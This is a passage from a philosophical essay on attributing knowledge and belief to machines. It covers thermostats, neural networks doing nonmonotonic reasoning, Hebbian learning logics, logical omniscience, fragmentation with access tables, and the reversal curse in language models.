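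The argument depends on three assumptions. The robots never forget, the environment determines which states they can start in, and the environment does not affect how their states change afterwards. Fagin and colleagues proved that S5 needs an extra axiom to describe systems that meet all three conditions, and that S5 alone is enough if we drop any one of them. They note that a machine with finitely many states must in general forget. A neural network running on a real computer is such a machine, so the extra axiom may not apply to it. Either way, we have to know something about how a system works before we can say which combinations of knowledge are possible for it.

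The definition also applies to McCarthy's thermostat. Suppose the thermostat is in the state that McCarthy described as believing that the room is too hot. If a lamp could put it in that state while the room was freezing, the thermostat does not know that the room is too hot, though it may know that the nearby air is. If we exclude lamps from the possible global states, it knows both. In either case, it also knows that its metal strip has bent. The definition therefore replaces McCarthy's tie with a long list of things the thermostat knows, and the most secure of these are about the thermostat itself.

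What a component knows therefore depends on which global states we count as possible. If Paris is the capital of France in all of them, then every component of every machine, including the thermostat, knows this. To say anything informative about a language model's knowledge of Paris, we have to include states in which France has a different capital and ask whether the model's weights would then have been different. They probably would, because the model would have learned from different text.

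### When the sensors make mistakes

Real sensors sometimes make mistakes, so suppose that each of the two gives the wrong reading 10 percent of the time, independently of the other, and that the four kinds of weather are equally likely. The unit fires unless both sensors read no, so its chances of firing are as follows.

| Weather | Chance that the unit fires |
|---|---|
| Hot and humid | 1 − (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.99 |
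| Hot and dry | 1 − (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.91 |
| Cool and humid | 1 − (0.9 × 0.1) = 0.91 |
| Cool and dry | 1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.19 |

The unit can now fire in any weather, so firing no longer counts as knowing that the weather is hot or humid, but it is still good evidence. The chances of firing in the four kinds of weather add up to 3.00, and the three hot or humid kinds contribute 2.81. Given that the unit has fired, the probability that the weather is hot or humid is therefore 2.81 ÷ 3.00, or 0.937. The two hot kinds contribute 1.90, so the probability that it is hot is only 0.633.

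One way to define belief is to require high probability instead of certainty. Suppose a component believes p if the probability of p, given the component's local state, is above 0.85. A firing unit then believes that the weather is hot or humid without believing that it is hot or believing that it is humid, just as the unit with perfect sensors knew the disjunction without knowing either part. About 6 percent of the time when the unit fires, the firing unit's belief is false because the weather is cool and dry.

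The third law, that whatever a component knows is true, does not hold for belief. The fourth and fifth laws do, because the probability of p depends only on the component's local state, so a component in that state is certain to be in a state that gives p that probability. The silent unit is a counterexample to the second law. Given silence, the probabilities that it is cool and that it is dry are each 0.90, but the probability that it is both is 0.81. The probability that if it is cool, then it is cool and dry is 0.91. The unit therefore believes this conditional and believes that it is cool, but does not believe that it is cool and dry.

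A second definition of belief ranks the global states from most to least plausible. A component believes p if p is true in all of the most plausible states that are compatible with its local state. In this example, we can rank states with fewer sensor errors as more plausible. The unit fires in the three error-free states where it is hot, humid, or both, so a firing unit again believes that it is hot or humid but doesn't believe either one on its own. The unit is silent in only one error-free state, where it is cool and dry, so a silent unit believes that it is cool, that it is dry, and that it is both.

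On this definition the second law holds again, along with the fourth and fifth. Beliefs can still be false, so a weaker law replaces the third, namely that a component never believes both p and its opposite, because at least one state is always most plausible. Logicians call this system KD45. But the definition also has a disadvantage. Suppose a component records the readings of twenty such sensors, each of which detects something that is equally likely to be present or absent. It believes that all twenty readings are correct, although the chance of this is only about 12 percent. We have to choose between a definition on which a component fails to combine its beliefs and one on which it can believe things that are probably false.

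Either way, belief depends on the environment as well as on the machine. If we move the same unit to a place where heat and humidity each occur 1 percent of the time, independently of each other, the probability that it is hot or humid when the unit fires drops to about 9 percent. Nothing inside the unit has changed, but on the first definition, the unit no longer believes that it is hot or humid when it fires.

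### Conclusions that a network withdraws

Many beliefs are about what is normally the case, such as the belief that birds fly. Someone who learns that Tweety is a bird will conclude that Tweety flies, then withdraw that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Monotonic Logic* (2001) describes such reasoning as tentative and open to retraction. It is called nonmonotonic because the set of conclusions can shrink as the information grows. Plausibility rankings allow for this if Tweety flies in the most plausible situations where Tweety is a bird, but not in the most plausible situations where Tweety is a penguin.

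Balkenius and Gärdenfors (1991), in *Nonmonotonic inferences in neural networks*, showed how to find conclusions of this kind in a network that settles into a stable state. They represent a proposition by a pattern of activity, which is present whenever each unit is at least as active as the pattern requires. To find out what the network concludes from a proposition, we hold the units in its pattern at the required levels and let the network settle. The network's conclusions are all the propositions whose patterns are then present. We have to hold the units because the network otherwise sometimes loses part of the input pattern.

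In their first example, input to units 1 and 2 activates unit 3. Adding unit 4 to the input switches unit 3 off, because unit 4 inhibits unit 3 more strongly than unit 2 excites it, so the larger input removes a conclusion.

Some laws of reasoning follow immediately from this definition. For example, every proposition follows from itself, and if two propositions follow from an input, so does their conjunction. Another law, Cumulativity, is less certain. It requires that two inputs lead to the same conclusions if each leads the network to conclude the other. Without it, we could not always say what a network concludes from "Tweety is a bird", because the answer might depend on whether we supplied that information or the network inferred it.

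Balkenius and Gärdenfors found a network that breaks this law. Units A and B excite each other, A also excites C, and B also excites D. C and D strongly inhibit each other. If we hold A active, C switches on before B has time to activate D, and then keeps D off. If we hold B active, D switches on first and keeps C off. So A and B lead to each other, but A leads to C and B leads to D. They then simulated many networks whose inputs combine more like those of biological neurons, so that one input cannot completely block another. All of these networks obeyed the law, but Balkenius and Gärdenfors had no proof that every such network would.

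### The bird and penguin network

Hannes Leitgeb's *Nonmonotonic Reasoning by Inhibition Nets II* supplies proofs for a simpler kind of network, in which each node is either on or off. A node is on if the input switches it on, or if an active node excites it through a connection that no other active node is blocking. Inhibitory links therefore act on connections rather than on nodes. If a finite network of this kind has no loops, it settles into exactly one stable state for each input, whatever state it starts from.

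Leitgeb's example has four nodes, plus one that is always on and makes no difference here. Node 1 excites nodes 2 and 3, and node 4 blocks the connection from 1 to 2. Leitgeb assigns a set of nodes to each proposition.

| Proposition | Nodes |
|---|---|
| It is a bird | 1 |
| It flies | 1 and 2 |
| It has wings | 1 and 3 |
| It is a penguin | 1 and 4 |

The network believes a proposition when all of that proposition's nodes are on. It believes that birds normally fly if, given only the nodes for "bird" as input, it settles into a state that includes the nodes for "flies". When the input is node 1 ("bird"), nodes 2 ("flies") and 3 ("has wings") switch on, so the network concludes that the bird flies and has wings. When the input is nodes 1 and 4, node 4 blocks the connection to node 2, and the network settles with nodes 1, 3 and 4 on. It still concludes that the animal has wings, but no longer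 that it flies.

The network even reaches a state that represents the animal as not flying. Leitgeb represents the negation of a proposition by all the nodes that the proposition leaves out, so "it does not fly" corresponds to nodes 3 and 4, which are both on. No node means "unless it is a penguin", and no single connection means that birds fly. Leitgeb attributes the belief that birds fly to the network as a whole.

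He proved that such networks match several systems of nonmonotonic logic that Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor had studied. In the weakest of these, called C, every claim leads to itself, logically equivalent premises lead to the same conclusions, and whatever follows logically from a conclusion is also a conclusion. Adding a conclusion to the premises also leaves the other conclusions unchanged. The other systems add rules to these.

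| System | Rule it adds | Networks that match it |
|---|---|---|
| C | None | Finite networks that settle into a single stable state for every input that stands for a proposition |
| CL | If each claim in a circle leads to the next, any of them leads to any other | Finite networks without loops |
| P | All the rules of CL, and if two claims each lead to a third, so does "one or the other" | Finite networks without loops in which adding labelled nodes to the input can switch other labelled nodes off but never on |
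| CM | The rules of C, and a logically stronger premise keeps all the conclusions of a weaker one | The networks for C, but without inhibition |

Matching means that every network in the right-hand column obeys the rules of its system (soundness), and that for any consistent set of "normally" beliefs that obeys those rules, there is a network of that kind with exactly those beliefs (completeness). Leitgeb proved this for CL in 2001, and the later paper added the other systems. The network with units A, B, C and D does not contradict these results, because it can settle into more than one stable state for the same input, and Leitgeb's definition excludes such networks.

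The completeness proof also shows how these networks relate to plausibility. Leitgeb ranks possible situations by how normal they are and builds a network with one node for each, which is on when its situation is ruled out. Suppose there are two situations, an ordinary bird that flies and a penguin that does not, and the penguin is less normal. The network switches on the penguin's node unless the ordinary bird's node is already on. The input "bird" rules out neither situation, so the network switches on the penguin's node and only the flying bird remains. The input "penguin" rules out the ordinary bird, so the penguin's node stays off and only the flightless penguin remains. In general, the nodes that stay off correspond to the most normal situations in which the input is true, and the network's conclusions are whatever is true in all of them.

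Leitgeb acknowledges that some of the conditions needed for system P lack independent justification. P requires a disjunction's pattern to consist of the nodes that the disjuncts' patterns share, and Leitgeb chose this mainly because it makes the proof work. An example from Balkenius and Gärdenfors shows that the same choice can fail in other networks. Nodes 1 and 2 together activate node 4, and so do nodes 2 and 3. But the two inputs share only node 2, which inhibits node 4. Each of the two claims therefore leads to a conclusion that their disjunction does not.

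### Adding learning

Leitgeb's networks never learn, so their general beliefs are fixed. Kisby, Blanco and Moss (2022), in *The Logic of Hebbian Learning*, extended the approach to networks that learn by Hebb's rule, which strengthens the connection between two nodes whenever both are active. The nodes in these networks are either on or off, and signals travel only forwards.

Kisby and colleagues illustrate this with another network that classifies animals as flying or not. One input node switches on for birds. A second switches on for penguins, orcas, zebras and pandas, which are all black and white. At first the network classifies birds as flying, wrongly including penguins. Kisby and colleagues then train it on an orca, a zebra and a panda. Each of these strengthens the connection from the black-and-white node to a hidden node that inhibits "flies". After all three, a penguin activates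 that hidden node, which cancels the signal from "bird", whereas an ordinary bird leaves it off. The network still classifies birds as flying but no longer includes penguins, although this training included no penguins.

Kisby and colleagues describe this as learning that penguins do not fly, but their formulas show only that the network has stopped concluding that they do. On their definition, the pattern for "does not fly" is every node except the one for "flies". A penguin does not activate the input nodes specific to orcas, zebras and pandas, so the network does not form the belief that penguins do not fly. Leitgeb's four-node network does form the negative belief, but only because the two remaining nodes happen to be on.

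The 2022 paper contains a proof that a set of axioms for Hebbian learning is sound, and leaves completeness open. Kisby, Blanco and Moss (2024), in *What Do Hebbian Learners Learn?*, obtained a stronger result for a network that repeats the same update until further repetition makes no difference to its conclusions. Write Prop(B) for the set of nodes that are on once the network has finished responding to input B, and Reach(S) for all the nodes that we can get to from S along connections. If the network trains in this way on input A, its new response to B is:

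Prop(B ∪ (Prop(A) ∩ Reach(Prop(A) ∩ Prop(B))))

In other words, the trained network responds to B as the original network would have responded to B plus some extra nodes. The extra nodes are those in the response to A that can be reached from any node the two responses share. If the responses share no nodes, training on A does not affect the response to B. The animal network is not quite the type of network this theorem covers, but it behaves similarly. "Bird" and "orca" activate no common nodes, so learning about orcas does not change the conclusion about birds.

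This equation lets one translate any statement about what the network will believe after training into a statement about the network before training. Kisby and colleagues' axioms for learning are therefore complete if the axioms for the untrained network are, but they left open whether those are complete. They checked the main proofs by computer.

### Whether the labels bring the sentences back

In all these results, someone has to decide which nodes stand for "bird". A critic might say that this only moves the sentences from the network into the labels. This is partly true, because Leitgeb's labels obey rules that mirror logic, so part of the logic comes from how we assign them. For example, the pattern for "p and q" must consist of the nodes for p together with the nodes for q, so a network that believes p and believes q also believes "p and q".

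Whether "flies" disappears when we add "penguin" depends on the connections as well as the labels. If we removed the inhibitory link, no labelling rule would bring the exception back. The labels also do not show that the network contains sentences. Leitgeb compares his networks with logic programs, in which a programmer might write the rule that something flies if it is a bird and the program does not classify it as a penguin. Each symbol in such a program has a meaning, and so does the rule, whereas in Leitgeb's networks only the patterns have meanings, not the nodes and connections that drive the process.

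The pattern for "bird and penguin" contains the pattern for "bird", which is a little like a sentence containing a clause. But combining sets of nodes, like adding word vectors, ignores order. The formulas in these results join whole propositions with words such as "and" and "not", and don't represent who did what to whom. We therefore cannot infer from these results that a network could represent such relations without a more sentence-like format.

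A more serious difficulty is that the logic does not determine the labels. Suppose we swap the labels "flies" and "has wings" in the bird and penguin network. The same four-node network now counts as believing that penguins fly but have no wings. The new beliefs obey every rule that the old ones did, because the rules concern only how beliefs relate to one another. To prefer one labelling, we need a connection to the world, such as evidence that node 2 tends to be on when the animal in front of the network can fly. Rosenschein's approach supplies this kind of correlation. We therefore need both approaches, because we can use correlation to identify what a pattern is about and the way the network settles to identify what it concludes from that pattern.

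Kisby and colleagues assume that we already agree on how to label the nodes, and in their 2022 paper call this a "major unresolved empirical issue". Labelling is manageable for inputs and outputs, where the designer knows which node means "bird", but much harder for hidden nodes. Learning makes it harder still, because training may change what a node stands for.

### From small networks to large ones

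Researchers have applied related methods to a few very small trained networks. *An ASP approach for reasoning on neural networks* (2022) describes tests on networks that had learned to solve the MONK's problems, a set of artificial classification tasks. One network had three hidden units and classified every case correctly. An automated reasoning program confirmed that typical cases in which the output unit was on satisfied the formula the network was supposed to have learned. The researchers also tested stricter versions of the formula, to check that the network had not learned one of those instead. These tests provide evidence about what the output unit had learned to represent, but the meaning of the hidden units remained an important open issue, even in a network this small.

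Language models differ from these networks in almost every relevant way. Their activations vary continuously, while most of the theorems concern nodes that are either on or off. Kisby and colleagues call this assumption clearly unrealistic in practice, and report that others have proved soundness, but not completeness, for graded activations. The 2024 theorem also requires direct connections between every pair of layers. The theorems assume that one unit's influence on another is fixed, but in a language model, attention changes how strongly one word's vector affects another depending on the text. Language models also learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from errors in the output to adjust the weights, rather than by Hebb's rule. A logic of backpropagation is still an open question in the 2024 paper.

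Completeness guarantees that for any set of beliefs that obeys the rules, some network has those beliefs, but a particular trained network may not have such a set. A language model might break Cumulativity, for example, by answering differently depending on whether the user states a fact or the model infers it. We cannot tell from the theorems whether this happens. They do show that a system can have an orderly set of general beliefs, with exceptions, without storing a sentence for any of them.

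The definition based on correlation has no such restrictions, since a language model's activations are a local state. But applying it raises the thermostat's problem again. After a user writes that the key is in the chest, the model's activations carry the information that the text says so. They carry the information that the key is in the chest only to the extent that such statements tend to be true. If correlation were all that mattered, we would have better grounds for saying that a language model has beliefs about text than that it has beliefs about keys, Paris or anything else outside the text.

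A network can also carry information that it doesn't use. If we cut the wire leading out of the heat and humidity unit, its firing indicates the weather just as well as before but no longer affects anything. By McCarthy's reasoning about the disconnected thermostat, the unit could still have beliefs. A representationalist would deny this because the unit's state no longer has the right causal role. The same question arises when a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's activations, detects information that may have no effect on what the network does.

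## When attributed beliefs fail to follow logic

Schwarz's *Logical omniscience* describes a chess player who makes a move that lets the opponent force checkmate two moves later. The player knows the rules and the position of every piece, which together imply that the move allows this checkmate. By Fagin and colleagues' definition, the player therefore knew about it. This is harmless for a designer's notion of knowledge, but it is a problem for belief. We attribute beliefs partly to predict what someone will do, and a player who believed that the move allowed checkmate would presumably not have made it.

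### Closure

Let B be the set of possible worlds that a believer has not ruled out, and suppose that someone believes a proposition when it is true in every world in B. Then:

1. If someone believes p, then p is true in every world in B.
2. If p implies q, then q is true in every world where p is true.
3. So q is true in every world in B, and the person believes q.

On the possible-worlds account, a system believes whatever is true in every world compatible with its beliefs. Its beliefs are therefore closed under logical consequence, meaning that it believes everything that follows from them. Necessary truths are true in every world, so every believer believes all of them. A thermostat that believes the room is too cold would also believe every theorem of arithmetic. Philosophers call such a believer logically omniscient.

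Defining belief as high probability only partly avoids this. A believer can then hold two beliefs without believing their conjunction, as the silent unit did with "it is cool" and "it is dry". But if p implies q, then q is at least as probable as p, so the believer must still believe everything that follows from each individual belief.

Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, give an example in which assuming logical omniscience leads to bad advice. Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem within seconds, but has left the answer on a note nearby. Watson should obviously look at the note. Standard decision theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so it implies that Watson is already certain of the answer and would gain nothing by looking.

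We could instead assign credences to sentences and require them to respect only the obvious steps of logic. For example, nobody who understands "and" should be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. Elga and Rayo show that this doesn't work either. Take a proof that leads from A₁ to Aₙ by obvious steps. If no step may lower the credence, then:

credence(A₁) ≤ credence(A₂) ≤ … ≤ credence(Aₙ)

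The credence in the conclusion must therefore be at least as high as the credence in A₁, however long the proof is. If a believer with a single set of credences gets every obvious step right, it must also get difficult proofs right.

### Two names for one planet

"Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are old names for the evening star and the morning star, which are both the planet Venus. On the usual view of names, "Hesperus is bright" and "Phosphorus is bright" are true in the same possible worlds, so on the possible-worlds account they express the same proposition. But a stargazer who did not know they were the same planet might accept the first sentence and reject the second, and we would like to say that this person believes one thing and not the other.

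If the objects of belief were sentences, both difficulties would disappear. The two sentences about Venus contain different words, and a list of sentences can include the premises of an argument without its conclusion. This is a good reason to describe beliefs using sentences, or propositions with a similar structure, but not yet a reason to think that the believer contains them.

Some cases may not need sentences as objects of belief. Schwarz imagines someone in a T-shirt who says, "I don't know if it's warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit." This person is sure that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, which is the same temperature, and lacks only a fact about the Fahrenheit scale. Similarly, the stargazer may not know which planet people call "Phosphorus". A set of possible worlds can represent this kind of ignorance, because people could have used these words differently.

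But some failures occur even when a person understands all the words. Schwarz taught his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. A two-digit number with digits a and b equals 10a + b, which is 9a + (a + b), and 9a is always divisible by 3. She already knew each step and what all the words meant, but she had not put the steps together. Schwarz concludes that people in such cases have the information but have trouble accessing it.

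### Logics that add sentences

Logicians have developed several ways to describe agents who miss consequences of what they believe. Halpern and Pucella compare four in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*. The paper is about knowledge, but its definitions allow an agent to "know" falsehoods, so they also suit belief.

| Approach | The agent believes p when | Where sentences come in |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | p is on the agent's list | A list of believed sentences |
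| Awareness | p is true in every world the agent considers possible, and the agent is aware of p | A list of sentences the agent is aware of |
| Algorithmic knowledge | A procedure answers "Yes" when given p | The procedure's input |
| Impossible worlds | p is true in every world the agent considers possible, and some of these worlds may break the laws of logic | A list of the sentences true in each impossible world |

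All four reintroduce sentences, but only in the theorist's description. A logician can write such a list for a thermostat, as McCarthy did with his three sentences, without claiming that the thermostat contains it. Algorithmic knowledge fits a language model particularly well, because we can type a sentence into the model and ask whether it is true. The sentence is then physically present in the input, but we still can't infer from this the format of the states that produce the answer.

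The drawback of these approaches is that they allow almost any set of beliefs. Halpern and Pucella review a proof that for any finite list of sentences, each approach can describe an agent who believes exactly those sentences. In the awareness approach, for instance, we can suppose the agent considers no world possible. Every sentence is then trivially true in all the worlds the agent considers possible, so the awareness list alone determines what the agent believes. The approaches therefore guarantee no general law about belief, not even that someone who believes "p and q" believes p.

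If we require the agent to consider at least one world possible, some laws of logic apply again to the agent's beliefs. In the awareness approach, an agent can then no longer believe both a sentence and its negation, because no possible world makes both true. We can still use the approach to describe people who overlook things, but not people who contradict themselves. We can describe both with impossible worlds, though Schwarz finds them unhelpful in the chess example. If the player imagined an impossible situation in which the move was safe, we should be able to say what happened in it. Perhaps the opponent's bishop could not move, or its move posed no threat, but the player believed neither.

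Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, proposed a more restrictive logic. An agent's implicit beliefs are everything that follows from its explicit beliefs, so closure holds for them. Levesque defined explicit belief using situations instead of possible worlds. A situation can leave a sentence undecided or support both the sentence and its negation. An agent explicitly believes a sentence when every situation in a certain set supports it. The agent can then explicitly believe p and "if p then q" without explicitly believing q, because the set may include a situation that supports both p and its negation. The negation of p is enough to support the conditional, so that situation supports both premises, but it need not support q.

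Levesque's logic doesn't need a list of believed sentences, but a sentence's form still affects whether it counts as believed. "p" and "p and (q or not q)" are true in the same possible worlds, yet a situation that leaves q undecided can support the first without supporting the second. The grammar is again part of our description of the belief. *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* extends this logic to several agents with beliefs about one another's beliefs, and adds the separate idea that an agent must be aware of a concept to have beliefs about it.

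### Storing "p or q" or working it out

Levesque's logic does not imply that the believer stores each explicit belief, though the word "explicit" can suggest this. In his logic, anyone who explicitly believes p also explicitly believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers similarly points out that if believing p brings with it a lasting belief in "p or q" for every q, an AI system may have infinitely many lasting beliefs, so nobody could list them all.

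Two language models might both answer "yes" when we ask whether the capital of France is Paris or Lyon. One has a separate entry for that disjunction. The other retrieves the fact that Paris is the capital and then applies a general procedure for "or". If we edited that fact in both models, only the second would change its answer. The second model could also handle "Paris or Reykjavik" without having learned anything about that pair, but it needs an extra step, which might go wrong in a long or complicated question.

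The two models would give the same answers to many ordinary questions. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, borrow an analogy from Rohit Parikh for such cases. Some people who order a book care only that it ships quickly, not whether the seller had it in a warehouse or printed it on demand. Likewise, someone who wants to predict a model's answers may care only whether the model can use the disjunction immediately, but someone who wants to predict the effects of an edit needs to know how the model produces the disjunction.

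A model may also have the belief "p or q" without having either half as a belief on its own, as when the heat and humidity unit fires. It then cannot infer "p or q" from p or from q, so we cannot assume that a network always stores what simple sentences describe and computes what complex ones describe.

### Fragmentation and access tables

David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker suggested another way to keep possible worlds as the objects of belief, by giving each believer several sets of worlds instead of one. Each set, or fragment, guides the believer in different situations. Closure holds within each fragment, but someone may believe p in one, believe "if p then q" in another, and believe q in none. *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* contains a logic with a similar structure, in which one agent resembles a society of minds whose beliefs can conflict.

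Elga and Rayo make this idea precise with access tables, which pair each condition a person may be in with the information available to them in that condition. They compare an ordinary phone book with one that lists the same entries by number. The two books contain the same information, but only the second lets us quickly find who has a given number. Human memory can work similarly. If someone mentions Beatrice Ogden, Jack immediately remembers that she lives in apartment 23-H, but if someone asks who lives in 23-H, he can't think of her name.

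| Condition | Information available to Jack |
|---|---|
| Asked for an apartment number, given a name | Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H |
| Asked for a name, given an apartment number | Nothing relevant |

In Elga and Rayo's preferred version, each row contains probabilities for sets of possible worlds, and these probabilities obey all the usual laws. To predict what someone will do, we find the row for their present condition and use its probabilities to work out which action has the highest expected utility. The rows don't have to correspond to parts of the believer's mind, so we can use the same table for believers that work very differently.

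Access tables can also handle some differences of wording. The stargazer may have the information that Venus is bright when asked about "Hesperus" but not when asked about "Phosphorus". The words appear in the condition, while the information is still a set of worlds. Elga and Rayo add that philosophers who distinguish several ways of thinking about one proposition are in effect also pairing the proposition with a condition for using it.

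Necessary truths are harder to handle because they are true in every world and so have probability 1 in every row. Someone who cannot say whether 4,731 is divisible by 3 must therefore lack some other information, such as whether the sentence "4,731 is divisible by 3" is true. So fragmentation has to be combined with the earlier reply about words, which again brings sentences into the account, this time as part of what the belief is about.

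Schwarz thinks fragmentation is closer to the truth than impossible worlds but still too crude. People can often combine two or three facts and act on the result but fail with seven or eight, and existing fragmentation models don't explain why. The information may be in the wrong format for the task, or the believer may have no quick way to find it. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* also distinguishes fragmentation from limits on how a thinker processes representations. Schwarz warns against assuming that the representations are sentences.

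### The reversal curse

Language models can have the same difficulty as Jack. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded 79 percent of the time. When given those parents and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33 percent of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Tom Cruise as her son. Yet "she is his parent" and "he is her child" are true in exactly the same worlds.

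Berglund and colleagues couldn't see GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI may have trained the model not to reveal information about private people. They therefore also trained models on invented facts, for example that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies". When the training sentences put the description before the name, the largest GPT-3 model supplied the name from the description 96.7 percent of the time. When the name came first, the model supplied it from the description 0 percent of the time and gave it no higher probability than a random name.

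Models can infer that B is A when a prompt states that A is B, so this failure is not a general inability to reason about such facts. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) also found the failure with symmetric relations, where the statement has the same form in both directions. The paper attributes most of the gap between directions to word order in training, and found that training on both orders nearly removed it.

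*Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) objects that reversing an English sentence often changes its meaning. For example, "A mental illness is the same as a physical illness" makes a different point from "A physical illness is the same as a mental illness". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a fair test needs a proper inverse for each relation. "Parent of" and "child of" are proper inverses, so the objection does not explain GPT-4's failure with celebrities.

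The gap between direct and reverse questions was much smaller in models from 2025. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first gave each model the original passage up to the missing name or detail, and counted the fact as encoded if the model could supply it. GPT-5 could answer direct questions about 82.9 percent of the facts it encoded and reverse questions about 74 percent. When it could generate intermediate text before answering, the gap shrank from 9 percentage points to 2. Without that text, every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. These figures are not directly comparable with GPT-4's, because the facts were different and Berglund and colleagues scored the answers more leniently.

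### An access table for a language model

One of Calderon and colleagues' examples is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Suppose a model has trouble with this fact in reverse, and behaves otherwise as their results would lead us to expect. Its access table might look like this:

| Condition | Information available to the model |
|---|---|
| Asked where Oasis played its first gig | Oasis first played at the Boardwalk |
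| Asked which famous band first played at the Boardwalk | Nothing relevant |
| Asked the same question, with four bands to choose from | Oasis first played at the Boardwalk |
| Asked the same question, with time to think | Often, that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk |

The third row reflects the finding that reverse questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice tests. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have learned the association in both directions and only have trouble recalling it. But the models could also answer these questions using only the forward direction. A model that sees "Oasis" among the options could retrieve where Oasis first played and compare that with the question. Similarly, an ordinary phone book is a poor way to find out who has a given number unless we have only a few names to check.

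Thinking might help in the same way, if the model lists likely bands and checks each one. Calderon and colleagues believe that thinking mainly helps models recall facts they have encoded. Their evidence is that thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the encoded facts that the thinking-optimised models had missed, but at most 20 percent of the facts they had not encoded. This result doesn't decide between the explanations, since checking candidates would also depend on an encoded fact.

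Elga and Rayo think we should say the model in the table believes that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk when the whole table predicts enough of what we would expect from a person who had that belief. They reject the rule that having the information in any one row is enough. Calderon and colleagues set a stricter standard for knowledge than for encoding. A model encodes a fact if it succeeds once in the original context, but knows it only if it correctly answers two direct and two reverse questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but when answering without thinking, they did not know between a quarter and a third of them.

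Even a model that answers in both directions may store the two directions separately. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to fill in hidden parts of sentences. This can overcome the reversal curse because the model sometimes has to predict the first name from the rest of the sentence. On invented facts about celebrities, one type of model reached 86.4 percent accuracy in reverse and another reached 45 percent. When the researchers never hid the first name, accuracy fell to zero.

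They then compared the models' activations for each fact with those for its reverse. The two were far apart, and a simple classifier could not reliably tell whether a step led from a fact to its reverse or to certain other facts. This suggests that the models had separate entries for a fact and its reverse, though the entries could still be connected in a more complicated way. Two entries and one shared entry could produce identical access tables, so we cannot tell how many entries there are from a table that gives the right predictions.

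Other methods address the reversal curse without training the model on each fact in reverse. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, added statements of identity to the training data and raised a small model's success rate on reversed facts from near zero to about 50 percent. Wang and Sun (2026), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, overcame the curse by changing the model's design instead of its data.

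The reversal curse does not show that language models lack inner sentences. A phone book consists entirely of written entries, yet it is easy to search by name and hard to search by number. A network with inner sentences could have the same limitation if it could find each sentence only by its first word.

### When fragmentation explains too much

An access table can fit any behaviour if we add a new row whenever a prediction fails. For example, ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible patterns of answers, and a table with a separate row for each question can fit any of them, but only by listing the answers. Elga and Rayo acknowledge this worry, which several critics have raised, and reply that a good table's conditions should be narrow enough to capture most of what the believer does, but broad enough to describe it systematically.

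The reversal curse does well by this standard. Berglund and colleagues chose the order of names and descriptions in training, and that order determined which questions the model could answer. A single distinction, between the learned direction and its reverse, therefore covered many facts, including some about fictitious people. The results also give no reason to add a separate row for every wording. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that closely followed the source text with more natural versions and found no significant effect in 104 statistical tests.

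A row should also predict more than the answers that led us to add it. If a model has no access to the fact about Oasis when someone mentions only the Boardwalk, it should also have trouble recommending an album by the band that first played there. If it easily recommends an Oasis album, the row was wrong, or at least too broad. We could keep the row by adding a condition for album recommendations, but we would need a reason to expect that condition to matter for other bands and clubs.

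An access table is informative when its rows predict behaviour and reflect differences we can find between situations. Elga and Rayo describe a witness who picks bearded men out of police line-ups but helps a sketch artist draw a beardless one. A second witness does the reverse. If we said only that each believes both that the culprit had a beard and that he did not, we would miss the difference between them. A table with one row for line-ups and another for sketches predicts what each will do next. But if the first witness started choosing beardless men at every second line-up, and we could find no difference between the occasions, adding rows for odd and even line-ups would merely record the inconsistency.

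## Dispositions and interpretation as grounds for attributing belief

To decide whether a model believes that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk, Elga and Rayo compare its whole access table with what we would expect of a person who had that belief. Dispositionalists and interpretationists go further and hold that the only facts about a system that bear on what it believes are how it would act in every situation and, on some versions, what it would feel. On these views, a belief attribution can be true of a network that contains no sentences, because the network's pattern of responses makes it true.

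### Why belief and desire come together

On Stalnaker's well-known 1984 formulation of this view, someone believes p if they are disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy their desires in a world where p and their other beliefs were true. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) quote it in *AI Wellbeing* with its counterpart for desire: someone wants p if they are disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring p about in a world where their beliefs were true.

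Each formula mentions the other attitude because behaviour supports attributing a belief only in combination with a desire. Suppose the household robot opens the chest whenever someone asks for the key. That would satisfy a desire to fetch the key if the key were in the chest, but it would also satisfy a desire to look busy without finding the key if the key were in the drawer. We therefore have to work out the robot's beliefs and desires together.

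Observing more behaviour rules out some of these pairs but can leave others. Suppose the robot has time to search only one place, and the expected value of searching a place is the robot's credence that the key is there multiplied by the value it puts on finding it there.

| | First description | Second description |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that the key is in the chest | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Value of finding it in the chest | 10 | 30 |
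| Value of finding it in the drawer | 10 | 5 |
| Expected value of opening the chest | 6 | 6 |
| Expected value of opening the drawer | 4 | 4 |

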